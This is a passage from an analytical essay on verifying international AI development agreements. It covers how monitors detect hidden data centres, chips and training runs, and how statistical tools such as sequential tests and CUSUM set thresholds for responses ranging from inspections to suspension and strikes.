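Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that monitors can still find most facilities of 10,000 H100 equivalents, mainly with satellites, and that detection becomes much harder below that size. Their main evidence is a classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. It found every facility above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the limit rests on this single analysis and that intelligence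 agencies may do better. They think nobody can rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100 equivalents if a state actively hides its facilities, although hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult.

How much these limits matter depends on the agreement. The largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has about 1.1 million H100 equivalents according to Epoch AI, more than a hundred times the size at which satellites become reliable. A rival could hardly build another that size unseen. But if an agreement set a low cap on training, a much smaller site could break it. At a typical 40 per cent utilisation, a thousand H100s would take about a month to pass the cap of 10^24 operations proposed by Scher and colleagues.

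None of this gives a likelihood ratio for cheating. Koopmanschap and Barten report how many data centres the classifier found, but not its false alarm rate. Their figures on cooling equipment allow a rough estimate of a different ratio, for whether a building is a data centre. About 3 per cent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. If every 10-megawatt data centre had one, a building of that size would be about 33 times as likely to have a tower if it were a data centre as if it were not. For ordinary air-conditioning units, which 43 per cent of commercial buildings have, the ratio is at most 2.3. But a permitted data centre needs as much cooling as a forbidden one, so the likelihood ratio for a violation, given a tower at a known data centre, is about one.

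*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) is similarly cautious. It considers satellites unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from others, and warns that data centres may even be mistaken for other industrial buildings. Infrared images can show that a data centre is in use, because its temperature stays within a narrow range all day, but not what it is used for. The Federation of American Scientists' study *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* treats imagery as one of several methods, useful for checking permits and company statements.

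Electricity records have the same weakness. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, which is probably an undercount. If a monitor flagged all of them and a violation was taking place at exactly one, at most 0.3 per cent of the flags would be correct. Officials have also identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States alone, some using up to 500 megawatts. Monitors could also get the records only if the rival's electricity companies cooperated.

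This suggests that a ratio of nine was too high for the undeclared building. That figure was based on the assumption that only one complying state in ten would have such a building. If commercial data centres of that size are common, most complying states will have them, and the ratio will be close to one.

### Counting chips

A state could instead count the chips that factories have made and compare the total with the chips it can locate. According to the Epoch AI data that Koopmanschap and Barten use, 20.2 million advanced AI chips have been produced worldwide, and public information links 15.7 million of them to an owner. Researchers have identified the facilities for only 15 per cent of the chips, though they were looking only for the biggest sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for.

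The AI Futures Project is more optimistic. It expects that governments working together could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips by combining customer records with the locations of giant data centres. *Introducing Plan A* describes the remaining 1.5 per cent as the amount a state might hide. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with the group's Daniel Kokotajlo, gives the corresponding figure as about 99 per cent of AI computing power in large data centres that states could declare. Both figures are forecasts of what a well-run agreement could achieve, whereas researchers have traced the 15.7 million from public sources.

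Even 1.5 per cent of 20.2 million chips is about 300,000, far more than a single run above a low limit would need. The group accepts this, and its proposal assumes that the other side will hide as much as it can. The proposal relies on the hidden share being too small to win a race. A state that trusted that argument could tolerate a lot of uncertainty about small violations.

A gap in the accounts is weak evidence of cheating if honest bookkeeping would leave a gap of similar size. Epoch AI's highest estimate of smuggling to China is more than five times its lowest, a difference of 1.3 million H100 equivalents. With errors that large, a discrepancy of 50,000 chips is nearly as likely in a complying state as in a cheating one. The accounts would become more informative once an agreement had been in force for a while, because both sides could track every new chip from the factory. Koopmanschap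 and Barten argue that if this tracking worked, both sides would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began.

### Telling a malfunction from cheating

Checks on the workload itself come closest to showing what the chips were computing, which is what matters. A verifier could record traces of the work, rerun a random sample and compare the results. If the declaration is true, they should match.

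Honest operators will sometimes fail this test. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists six reasons why a repeated computation may differ from the original. Some programs use random numbers. Computers also round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the answer slightly. Hardware can fail too, but rarely. One study cited in the paper found at most about one memory error per billion hours of a device's operation, and another found at most about thirty. At the higher rate, 200 sites with 20,000 chips each would have around a thousand such errors a year, if each chip counts as one device. A verifier that tested small samples would find very few of them. The paper describes all six problems as fairly easy to fix, for example by recording the random numbers and repeating any computation that doesn't match.

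If engineers manage this, workload checks could have a far lower false alarm rate than satellites. But many of the devices do not exist yet or have never been tested against a determined attacker, so nobody can measure their error rates in realistic use. Power measurements will also have a margin of error, and a secret workload smaller than that margin might go undetected.

A failed check does not show what caused it. The operator may have lied about the work, a chip may have malfunctioned, or the checking software may have misjudged an unusual but permitted program. A government that treats every failed check as cheating will soon destroy the agreement with false accusations. But if it attributes every failure to a technical fault, a rival could cheat and use that excuse.

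Repeating the test helps with random hardware faults, because they rarely occur twice in the same place. It doesn't help much with a software bug, which will produce the same mismatch every time, just as cheating might, so the two results are correlated signals. Engineers would need to repeat the check with independently written software or examine the underlying records. The two governments would also have to run tests to learn which faults to expect, and agree in advance on a series of further disclosures that would end in a finding of either error or cheating.

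### Insiders and intelligence agencies

Someone who worked on a secret run knows its purpose, which instruments can't reveal. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists many possible sources, including researchers, managers, construction workers, maintenance staff and suppliers. It describes whistleblower programmes and interviews as relatively simple to set up, but calls the effectiveness of both, and of national intelligence, "unclear". Smaller facilities have fewer employees, so human sources become scarcer at about the same facility size at which satellites become unreliable.

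No false alarm rate exists for these sources either. A complying state will have some employees who resent their employer, and others who see part of a secret but permitted military project and misunderstand it. Rewards for information would bring in more true reports and more invented ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests paying only when investigators can independently confirm an allegation. This would discourage false reports, but it wouldn't help a government decide what to believe before confirmation.

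### Investigating an ambiguous finding

With so many weak signals, most findings will be ambiguous, and a state usually does best to collect more evidence before it does anything drastic. The same paper sets out a sequence for doing this. The verifier first asks for clarification, ideally through a permanent commission of experts from both sides. If the answer doesn't resolve the matter, it investigates the site, organisation or employees in question more intensively than it could investigate everyone. The International Atomic Energy Agency does something similar when it recounts all the material at a nuclear facility, which is slow and expensive. The verifier then moves to more intrusive methods, such as having inspectors read code that they would normally never see. In extreme cases, it could demand that the other side turn off some or all of its AI clusters during the investigation. This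 would be a partial penalty, meant to deter a state from committing many small, ambiguous violations that add up to a large one.

In the base-rate example, the probability of a violation at the flagged site was 29 per cent after two independent signals. Suppose inspectors then make a visit that is independent of the earlier signals, catches 80 per cent of violations and has a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. If they find evidence of a violation, the probability rises to 97 per cent. If they find nothing, it falls to about 7 per cent, below the threshold for suspending the agreement. The visit is worth making because either result would settle whether to suspend.

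If the suspected state refuses the visit, its refusal is weak evidence of cheating as long as many complying states would refuse too. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* raises the option of making refusal itself a breach of the agreement. Fewer complying states would then refuse, so a refusal would be stronger evidence of cheating.

### The observability critique of deterrence

Some strategists would rely on threats instead of an agreement. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a form of deterrence in which each power would sabotage any attempt by the other to dominate through AI. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) replies that this works only if each side can see what the other is doing. In its example of a false alarm, the United States notices that China is stockpiling advanced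 chips and concludes that it is surging ahead, when China is preparing a national cloud computing service. The United States responds with sabotage, and China may retaliate. In the opposite case, American agencies miss a new model architecture, and China gets superintelligence first.

The critique gives four reasons to expect such errors. First, chips and data centres are poor proxies for progress. In January 2025, for example, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model that had needed much less infrastructure than its US rivals. Second, progress may come faster than agencies can interpret it. Third, many laboratories are developing AI, so there is more to watch. Fourth, the spying that deterrence requires could provoke the other side, particularly since the same spies could steal the technology.

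Four problems make it harder to tell from monitoring whether a rival is cheating. Poor proxies have likelihood ratios close to one, so their signals barely change the prior probability. Fast progress leaves less time to wait for a second signal. Monitoring more sites produces more false alarms. A rival that expects spies has a reason to feed them false information, which makes several sources unreliable at once.

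AI Frontiers recommends tracking more indicators, including algorithms, talent and energy, and setting clear thresholds for action. More indicators will help only if analysts combine them carefully. Suppose an agency watches six independent indicators, each with a 1 per cent false alarm rate, and reports a site whenever any of them looks suspicious. It will wrongly report almost 6 per cent of complying sites, or about 12 out of 200. If it reports a site only when at least two indicators look suspicious, false alarms become rare, but it will miss more violations.

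The critique is stronger against deterrence without an agreement than against an agreement with inspections. A state that relies on sabotage has to judge how close its rival is to superintelligence, which no instrument measures. Under an agreement, monitors have to determine whether an undeclared run passed a fixed limit, and they can ask to inspect the building. This is easier to judge, although the limit is only a proxy for capability.

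### Measuring the false alarm rate

The most useful missing number is the false alarm rate, and the two powers could measure it by testing each check at sites that both accept as honest. If a check raises no false alarms in n independent trials, they can be 95 per cent confident that its true rate is below about 3/n. They would need about 300 clean trials to show that the rate is below 1 per cent. In the 200-site example, one alarm could justify suspending the agreement if the rate were 0.12 per cent. They would need 2,500 clean trials to show a rate that low, or about a year of monthly checks at all 200 sites. They would need more than 30,000 to show that the rate is low enough for one alarm to justify a strike.

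One precedent is the international Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley thinks two decades is too long for AI and proposes short, repeated rounds of testing, which could start before any treaty exists. He wants the testers to agree beforehand on how a cheat might behave, and to publish their conclusions with ranges of uncertainty even when the methods must stay secret.

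## How the time left before breakout changes the threshold

The action threshold comes from comparing acting now with never acting, but a government can usually also wait for better evidence before deciding. Waiting helps if a good test will be ready soon, but does harm if the rival breaks out first. The evidence a state should require therefore depends on how much time is left before breakout, as well as on how harmful each of the two errors would be.

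### What a month of waiting is worth

Suppose the analysts now think there is a 30 per cent chance of a violation at the undeclared building, and ministers are deciding whether to suspend the agreement. As before, B is 6, C is 1 and the threshold is 14 per cent. (These numbers and those below about the building are illustrative.) Suspending at once is better than never suspending, since it is worth 0.3 × 6 − 0.7 × 1 = 1.1 units on average.

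Within a month, however, inspectors could finish a test that catches 80 per cent of violations and wrongly flags 5 per cent of complying sites. If the test flags the building, the probability of a violation rises to 87 per cent and the government suspends. If it finds nothing, the probability drops to 8 per cent and the government holds back. Waiting is worth 0.3 × 0.8 × 6 − 0.7 × 0.05 × 1, or about 1.4 units. Compared with suspending immediately, the government saves 0.67 units by avoiding nearly all wrongful suspensions, but loses 0.36 by failing to act on the fifth of violations that the test misses.

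That assumes suspension will work as well in a month as it would today, but a cheating rival may break out first. Let q be the chance that the response window closes during the month. The government won't know that it has closed, so it will still suspend wrongly whenever the test flags a complying site, but it will avert the loss from a detected violation only with probability 1 − q. Waiting is therefore worth 1.44(1 − q) − 0.035, which is less than the 1.1 from suspending now once q exceeds about 21 per cent. Above that level, the government should suspend at once, even on evidence that would not justify suspension if it had more time.

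A response can also lose its effect gradually. If a month's delay makes suspension a fifth less useful, because the monitoring state has further to catch up, that state loses as much by waiting as it would from a 20 per cent chance that suspension comes too late to work. The test may also become less informative if the rival notices the inspectors' interest and cleans up the site.

A state has no reason to wait for a test that is too weak to change its decision. If the test caught only half of violations and flagged a fifth of complying sites, a clean result would leave the probability of a violation at 21 per cent, still high enough to suspend.

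### How the demand falls as the deadline approaches

A government that can safely wait for one more test should suspend immediately only if even a clean result would leave the probability above 14 per cent. With the 80 per cent test, this requires a probability above 44 per cent before the test. The table extends the calculation to several independent monthly tests and gives the probability above which the government should suspend, assuming that the window is still open.

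| Tests it can finish before the last useful date | Window certain to stay open until then | 10% chance each month that the window closes early |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 53% |
| 2 | 79% | 50% |
| 1 | 44% | 36% |
| 0 | 14% | 14% |

If the government has three months left to act and there is no risk of an early breakout, it should require near certainty. A modest monthly risk of early breakout lowers the threshold to about 53 per cent. More time would barely raise it, because test results that are months away are of little use if suspension may no longer work when they arrive. On the last date when suspension can work, further tests can't help, and the government should act if the probability of a violation is above p*.

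After that date the threshold rises again, because B falls. If suspension would now avert only 3 units instead of 6, the threshold is 25 per cent. At 1 unit it is 50 per cent, and at zero no amount of proof would justify suspending the agreement to prevent the breakout. A government that waits for certainty may therefore get it only when suspension can no longer prevent the breakout.

A closing window never lowers the required probability of a violation below p*. For a missile strike, with B at 9, C at 20 and a threshold of 69 per cent, attacking at a 30 per cent probability is 11.3 units worse on average than doing nothing, whether the window closes tomorrow or next year. Officials who say that this is the last chance to strike have given a reason to stop waiting, but the evidence may still be too weak to justify a strike. If it doesn't improve in time, the government should let the chance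 pass and rely on milder responses, some of which may slow the rival down.

### Wald's sequential test

The table assumes one test a month, but monitors often get a stream of small observations, such as weekly power readings. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald developed a method for deciding when to stop collecting such observations. *Sequential Analysis* (Tartakovsky, Nikiforov and Basseville, 2014) describes the method as a more efficient form of the Neyman-Pearson test, which fixes the number of observations in advance.

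In Wald's test, the observer multiplies together the likelihood ratios of all the observations so far and compares the product with two boundaries. If the product reaches the upper boundary, the observer concludes that the site is cheating. If it reaches the lower one, the observer concludes that the site is complying. Between the two, the observer takes another reading. The boundaries follow from the error rates that the observer will accept:

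upper boundary = (1 − beta) / alpha

lower boundary = beta / (1 − alpha)

With a false alarm probability of 1 per cent and a miss probability of 10 per cent, the boundaries are 90 and about 0.1.

Suppose each weekly reading separates cheating from complying sites by a d-prime of 1. A fixed-length test would need about 13 readings to reach those error rates. By Wald's approximation, the sequential test needs an average of 7.6 readings if the site is cheating and 4.4 if it is complying. It saves time because an observer can stop early after several strong readings in a row. In 1948 Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer readings on average in either case.

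Better instruments save even more time. In *Detecting Changes in Real-Time Data*, Johnson, Moriarty and Peskir stress the signal-to-noise ratio, which in this example is the square of d-prime. Doubling d-prime would cut the test's average length to a quarter.

Their review also covers a Bayesian version, in which the observer starts with a prior probability of a violation, updates it after each reading, and stops when it crosses an upper or lower limit. Ministers may find this version easier to use because they can compare the updated probability directly with p*.

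Two of Wald's assumptions cause problems in a treaty crisis. The first is that testing has no deadline. His test is short on average, but a run of ambiguous readings can prolong it past the last useful date. Mathematicians have since solved versions with a fixed time limit, in which the boundaries change as the deadline approaches. The first column of percentages in the table is an upper boundary of this kind. The lower boundary, below which further testing is pointless, is 1 per cent with one test left and rises to meet the upper boundary at 14 per cent when no tests are left.

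Wald's calculation also treats the readings as independent. Weekly power readings from one building are not, because an ordinary data centre that draws as much power as a training site will look suspicious every week.

### Detecting when a rival starts to cheat

Wald's test assumes that the site has been either cheating or complying all along. A treaty monitor also has to watch sites that comply today but might start cheating later. Statisticians call the problem of spotting such a change as soon as possible quickest detection. The best-known method is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which E. S. Page published in 1954.

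The monitor keeps a running score for each site, multiplies it by the likelihood ratio of every new reading, and raises an alarm when the score reaches a set level. Whenever the score falls below 1, the monitor resets it to 1. Without the resets, the score of a site that had complied for years would fall so low that a new violation might take months to raise it to the alarm level.

Raising the alarm level makes false alarms rarer but delays detection. Tartakovsky and colleagues write that wanting to detect a change quickly makes an observer "trigger-happy", and that trying too hard to avoid false alarms leads to long delays. The table shows this trade-off for weekly readings with a d-prime of 1, calculated with a standard approximation.

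| Average time between false alarms at one complying site | Average delay before the monitor detects a violation |
|---|---|
| 2.3 years | 6 weeks |
| 6.5 years | 8 weeks |
| 18 years | 10 weeks |
| 200 years | 15 weeks |

Making false alarms almost three times rarer adds only about two weeks to the delay. A monitor of 200 sites would need to meet the standard in the last row to keep false alarms to one a year in total. If breakout takes twelve months and a response needs two months to work, an alarm after 15 weeks leaves the government more than six months to decide.

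But the result depends heavily on the quality of the readings. If the d-prime of each reading were 0.5 instead of 1, limiting false alarms to one a year across the 200 sites would raise the average delay to about 49 weeks, which is too late. No alarm level would then give the government both few false alarms and a timely warning.

Johnson and colleagues report that, for a given average time between false alarms, CUSUM has the shortest possible worst-case detection delay. Like the Neyman-Pearson test, it needs no prior. The last time the score stood at its reset level also gives a rough date for the start of the change. That date is useful because the length of the response window depends on when the secret run began.

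The Russian mathematician Albert Shiryaev developed an alternative that uses a prior for when a change will happen. The observer raises the alarm when the probability that the change has already happened reaches a chosen level. If no more than one alarm in ten should be false, that level is 90 per cent.

A related rule, the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, treats every start date as equally likely. In *Nearly Optimal Change-Point Detection with an Application to Cybersecurity*, Polunchenko, Tartakovsky and Mukhopadhyay (2012) compared it with CUSUM on real network traffic during a computer attack, and the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure raised the alarm sooner. According to Johnson and colleagues, the measure of delay that this rule minimises suits cases where false alarms do little harm and delay does a lot of harm, since the observer expects some false alarms before the real change. Under an AI agreement,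 those conditions fit a trigger for asking questions much better than a trigger for sanctions.

### What plutonium accounting has shown

Nuclear safeguards have used these methods for decades. A plant that extracts plutonium from spent fuel compares the plutonium that came in with what went out, and adjusts for changes in its stock. The balance should be zero apart from measurement error, so a large shortfall may mean someone has diverted material to a weapon.

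Plants traditionally drew up this balance at long intervals. Around 1980, researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory began developing ways to analyse much more frequent balances. Cobb (1981), in *Sequential Tests for Near-Real-Time Accounting*, argued that sequential tests suit such data because the figures arrive one after another. Markin and Shipley (1982), in *Timely Detection of Materials Loss*, compared Wald's test with Page's on simulated balances and reported that sequential tests detect a loss sooner on average than tests of fixed length. Inspectors later adopted frequent accounting. Richet (2014), in *Near Real Time Accountancy at JNC-1*, dates its introduction at a Japanese plutonium fuel plant to 1999.

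Frequent accounting of nuclear material improves the detection of a sudden loss but reduces the chance of noticing a slow one, as Burr, Hamada and colleagues (2015) explain in *Hybrid Statistical Testing for Nuclear Material Accounting Data and/or Process Monitoring Data*. *Sequential test procedures for near-real-time accountancy* makes the more general point that no procedure can be both the most sensitive and the most timely.

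The same would be true of an agreement that counted chips. Suppose each monthly count has an independent error with a standard deviation of 10,000 chips, and both sides accept a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm per year. Monthly checks would catch a sudden diversion of 50,000 chips 99 per cent of the time, but would catch a leak of 3,000 a month within the year only 11 per cent of the time. A check of the annual total would catch 27 per cent of such leaks, but only 42 per cent of the sudden diversions, possibly many months late. (These figures are illustrative.)

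Burr and colleagues therefore combine two tests. One checks each accounting period for a sudden loss, and the other carries its score from one period to the next to find slow losses. By convention, the whole system is allowed a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm per year, so engineers have to divide that allowance between the tests, and each extra test leaves less for the others.

Good statistics can't make up for imprecise measurement. In one example from Burr and colleagues, a plant processes 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, and its annual balance has a standard deviation of 24 kilograms. A diversion would have to be about 3.3 standard deviations, or 79 kilograms, to be detected with 95 per cent probability at the usual false alarm rate. (They print 92 kilograms, which does not match their inputs.) Inspectors want to be able to detect a loss of 8 kilograms. Frey, Bakel and colleagues,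 in *A dissolver diversion scenario illustrating the value of process monitoring*, likewise found that even the most optimistic methods of frequent accounting had a low chance of detecting an 8-kilogram loss at large plants such as Rokkasho in Japan.

Fast measurements are also often indirect. At the THORP plant in England, operators estimated plutonium almost daily from the density of the solution in the tanks, because they measured the plutonium concentration much less often. Burr and colleagues point out that a thief could exploit this by replacing some of the solution with another liquid of the same density. An AI monitor that relied on power readings between inspections would have a similar weakness, because a rival could make a forbidden training run draw power like a commercial service.

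### How the response window shrinks during a pause

The examples so far treat the length of the window as given. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), by Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models how it changes over the life of an agreement. The model assumes that a leader and a follower both stop developing more capable AI but keep installing chips, so their computing capacity doubles every six months.

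The follower starts the pause six months behind. If it secretly resumed work on the first day, it would need twelve months to reach the leader's frozen level. Catching up would take longer than six months because the follower initially gets 81 per cent of its progress by learning the leader's methods, and it has less left to learn as it gets closer. A follower that waited two years before cheating would need only 5.74 months, because by then it would have many more chips. The response window is this catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its own programme. In Gan's main example, that restart time is zero.

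| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Findings per month needed to deter cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 |

The gap in capability between the two countries is the same in every row. A government that tracked only this gap would think it was as safe after two years as on the first day, even though it had lost more than half of its time to respond. A fixed deadline for detection, like the timeliness goals of nuclear inspectors, would also fail because it ignores this loss of time. In Gan's example, monitors who take ten months to detect cheating would be in time at the start of the pause but too late a year into it.

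The last column comes from a simple game. Each country gets 2.5 units from mutual restraint, 3.2 from a successful breakout, and 1.0 if the other side discovers the cheating in time and restarts, which leads to an open race. Cheating is no better than complying once the chance of discovery reaches (3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0), or 32 per cent. If findings arrive at random at a rate of m per month, the chance of at least one during a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). With a twelve-month window, a 32 per cent chance requires 0.032 findings a month, or one every 31 months on average. After two years, the shorter window requires one every 15 months.

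A country will not pay more for monitoring than it gains from the agreement. At Gan's baseline cost, the two sides would pay for at most 0.056 findings a month, which is enough to deter cheating while the window is longer than 6.89 months. The window shrinks to that length after 18.9 months, and from then on, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost delays that point to 31.8 months, while doubling it prevents any agreement from the start. Gan chose the payoffs and costs as illustrations, so the dates are not forecasts.

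A 32 per cent chance of detection gives poor protection if deterrence fails. Gan notes that a rival that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. To cut that to 20 per cent, which is the miss rate of the test at the undeclared building, monitors would need 0.134 findings a month at the start, more than twice what the two countries would pay for. The 32 per cent figure also depends on how much the rival values a breakout. If a successful one were worth 4 units to it instead of 3.2, deterrence would require a 50 per cent chance of detection. A government can rely on 32 per cent only if it is confident that the rival weighs the gains and risks as the model does.

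### What false findings would do to the agreement

In Gan's model, a complying country never triggers a finding of violation, so the false alarm probability is zero and the other side can restart without hesitation. Gan acknowledges this limitation and expects that false findings could make cooperation harder.

Suppose false findings arrive at a rate of 0.01 a month, or one every eight years or so. The chance of at least one during a 36-month pause is 1 − e^(−0.36), or about 30 per cent. (The calculations here are illustrative additions to Gan's model.)

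A finding is then only moderate evidence. Early in the pause, a cheating country would produce 0.042 findings a month, counting both true and false ones, and a complying country would produce 0.01, so the likelihood ratio is about 4.2. If the prior probability of cheating is 5 per cent, a finding raises it to 18 per cent. That is just above the 14 per cent threshold for suspending the agreement, but about four in five suspensions made on this evidence would be mistakes.

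The prospect of those mistakes would weaken the agreement. If every finding led the other side to restart, a complying country would face a 30 per cent chance of ending up in the race anyway, and the value of restraint would fall from 2.5 to about 2.05. Cheating would become more tempting, so monitors would need a 52 per cent chance of catching it instead of 32. That would take 0.052 true findings a month, but because the two countries would gain less from the agreement, they would pay for only enough monitoring to produce 0.039. In this rough version, one false finding every eight years is enough to stop the agreement from starting.

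The obvious remedy is to check a finding before restarting, but checking uses up part of the window. Gan calculates that if the leader needs one month to restart, the last date on which cooperation can hold moves from month 18.9 to month 14.8, and if it needs two, to month 10.9. A month spent checking would have the same effect as a month spent restarting, so each would make that date about four months earlier. A state could reduce the total delay by preparing to restart while the inspectors are still at work.

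### When nobody knows how long the window is

Gan's windows are exact because the model defines them. A real government would not know its own window to within several months, partly because it would not know what counts as a decisive lead. In Gan's main example, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the frozen leader after a year. But even if the leader waits the full 36 months, it is the first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6, so the follower's breakout is not decisive if all that matters is getting there first.

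When two countries have equal capability, whether an agreement can start and how long cooperation can last depend on how large a lead counts as decisive. If a lead equal to six months of full-speed progress is decisive, no agreement can start at Gan's baseline cost. If the lead has to be twelve months, cooperation can last until month 12.4, and if it has to be eighteen, until month 22.8.

Forecasts of AI progress are uncertain too. Gan cites AI Futures Project forecasts of how long AI will take to go from automating machine-learning software engineering to surpassing the best human experts. The median estimates range from 9 to 18 months, but the forecasters see a 10 per cent chance that it will take more than 3.6 years in one version and more than 15.5 years in another. Doubling this period hardly changes Gan's final date, partly because Gan keeps the follower's initial catch-up time at twelve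 months in both cases. The growth of computing power matters more. If capacity doubles every three months instead of six, cooperation can last only until month 10.9.

When estimates are this uncertain, their average is a poor guide. Suppose half of the analysts watching the undeclared building think the window will close within a month, and the other half think it will stay open for another eleven months. The average is six months, and a government sure it had that long should wait for the next test. But if it gives both groups equal weight, there is a 50 per cent chance that the window will close before the test is finished. The probability of a violation needed to justify suspending at once is then 21 per cent, so a government that puts the probability at 30 per cent should act now. Analysts would help more by reporting the chance that the window will close before the next useful result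 than by giving a single best estimate of breakout time.

The window may also have closed already, and this possibility has the opposite effect. If there is a 50 per cent chance that suspension would come too late, B effectively falls from 6 to 3 and the threshold rises from 14 to 25 per cent. At a 30 per cent probability of cheating, suspension is no longer worthwhile if the chance that it would come too late is above 61 per cent. Ministers should therefore ask separately whether time may run out soon and whether it already has. They could easily confuse the two questions, because a long-running violation tends to produce more evidence and leave less time to respond. A building that has drawn full power for nine months looks more suspicious than one that has done so for a month, but a response is also more likely to come too late.

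An agreement can reduce this uncertainty by making the window longer. Gan proposes that both sides commit to the same safety research and verify it, which makes the pause more valuable to each side and extends cooperation in the main example from month 18.9 to month 25.5. A limit on new chips would address the cause more directly, since the window in the model shrinks only because computing capacity keeps growing during the pause.

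## Different thresholds for responses of different severity

The government usually has several possible responses, and a strike that is better than holding back can still be much worse than suspending the agreement. The government therefore calculates pB − (1 − p)C for each response and chooses the one with the largest result. If every result is negative, it holds back.

Suppose the monitoring state can demand an inspection of the undeclared building, suspend the agreement or strike the site. As before, suspension has a B of 6 and a C of 1, and a strike has a B of 9 and a C of 20. An inspection has a B of only 3, but a C of 0.1. The numbers for the responses in this section are illustrative. The table shows the average value of each response.

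| Probability of a violation | Inspection | Suspension | Strike | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | −0.04 | −0.86 | −19.42 | Hold back |
| 10% | 0.21 | −0.30 | −17.10 | Inspection |
| 32% | 0.89 | 1.24 | −10.72 | Suspension |
| 70% | 2.07 | 3.90 | 0.30 | Suspension |
| 90% | 2.69 | 5.30 | 6.10 | Strike |

Inspection becomes the best choice when the probability of a violation is above about 3 per cent, suspension when it is above about 23 per cent, and a strike when it is above about 86 per cent. Given the satellite images, the probability is 32 per cent, so suspension is still the best response.

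### Why the switching points are higher

Taken alone, suspension has a threshold of 14 per cent and a strike 69 per cent. Those figures assume that the alternative is to do nothing. But at 20 per cent the government could inspect instead of suspending, which would avert half as much loss at a tenth of the harm. It should move to the more severe response only if the extra loss averted outweighs the extra harm. If response 2 is more severe than response 1, the switching point is

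p = (C₂ − C₁) / [(B₂ − B₁) + (C₂ − C₁)].

Moving from inspection to suspension adds 3 to B and 0.9 to C, so the threshold is 0.9/3.9, or 23 per cent. Moving from suspension to a strike also adds 3 to B but adds 19 to C, so the threshold is 19/22, or 86 per cent. With a 5 per cent prior, a strike requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 120, almost three times the 42 required when the only alternative was to do nothing.

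Some responses are never the best choice, however strong the evidence. Suppose trade sanctions would avert 4 units of harm if the suspected state is violating the agreement and do 1.5 units of needless harm if it is complying. Suspension averts more harm and does less, so the government would always prefer suspension. With other responses, this is harder to see. An open cyberattack on the building's power supply might have a B of 7 and a C of 8, both between the figures for suspension and a strike. The cyberattack is better than doing nothing above 53 per cent, but it is better than suspension only above 87.5 per cent, where a strike is better than both. If the cyberattack's C were 5, it would be the best choice between 80 and 88 per cent.

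The B of an inspection depends on what the government does afterwards, because an inspection alone doesn't stop a training run. Suppose inspectors catch 80 per cent of violations, and the government then suspends the agreement. If the delay reduces what suspension averts from 6 units to 3.75, B is 0.8 × 3.75, or 3. If the delay did no harm, B would be 0.8 × 6, or 4.8, and the government should prefer inspection to suspension up to a probability of 43 per cent. That is close to the 44 per cent in the previous section, which assumed a free test and a window certain to stay open.

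### Private queries and inspections

A private query is quick, and a government can drop it without embarrassment. Scher and colleagues would give the other side five days to explain itself. The main harm is that the question may reveal what the monitoring state knows and how it found out. B is small because a cheating government can lie, although inspectors can then check its story.

Queries are most useful for weak alarms. In the example of 200 monitored sites, the probability of a violation after one alarm was about 2 per cent, too low for an inspection. If a query averts 0.5 units of harm and causes 0.005 units, its threshold is 1 per cent. The 2 per cent probability exceeds that threshold, so the government should ask about the alarm before it demands access.

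An inspection has a larger B because a building is harder to fake than an answer. Its C depends mostly on what else is in the building. If it is a secret but permitted military site, the inspectors will learn secrets, which can't be undone, and the inspected state may want to leave the agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) suggest using AI systems as inspectors. Such a system could examine code on the premises and report only whether the site was creating a dangerous new model. If both sides trusted the system, this would reduce C without reducing B much.

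*Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that turning off the suspected state's declared clusters during an investigation would rule out an ongoing violation on them, but could be very expensive. The shutdown would not affect the undeclared building unless that building was switched off too. It therefore has a low B and a high C in this case.

Mild responses may work better when a state can also threaten a severe one. In their proposal for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the threat of sabotage gives a state leverage to demand inspections. *Refining MAIM* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) objects that this is circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish a violation that it could detect only through the inspections the threat is meant to secure. The objection is weaker once an agreement gives inspectors a right of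 access, since anyone can see whether the other side has let them in.

### Sanctions and resumed development

Scher and colleagues list sanctions including trade restrictions, limits on assets and visa bans. A government can lift them if it turns out to be wrong, but they are public, so it would have to admit the mistake. Sanctions between two large economies would also hurt the state that imposed them.

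The main weakness of embargoes and sanctions is that they act slowly. An embargo on AI chips leaves the installed ones running. MIRI expects the stock of chips in countries outside an agreement to shrink as hardware breaks and becomes obsolete, but too gradually to help much against a breakout that takes twelve months. Sanctions may also fail altogether. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not make North Korea give up its nuclear weapons programme. An embargo has a larger B if the rival still needs to import parts to finish the secret run.

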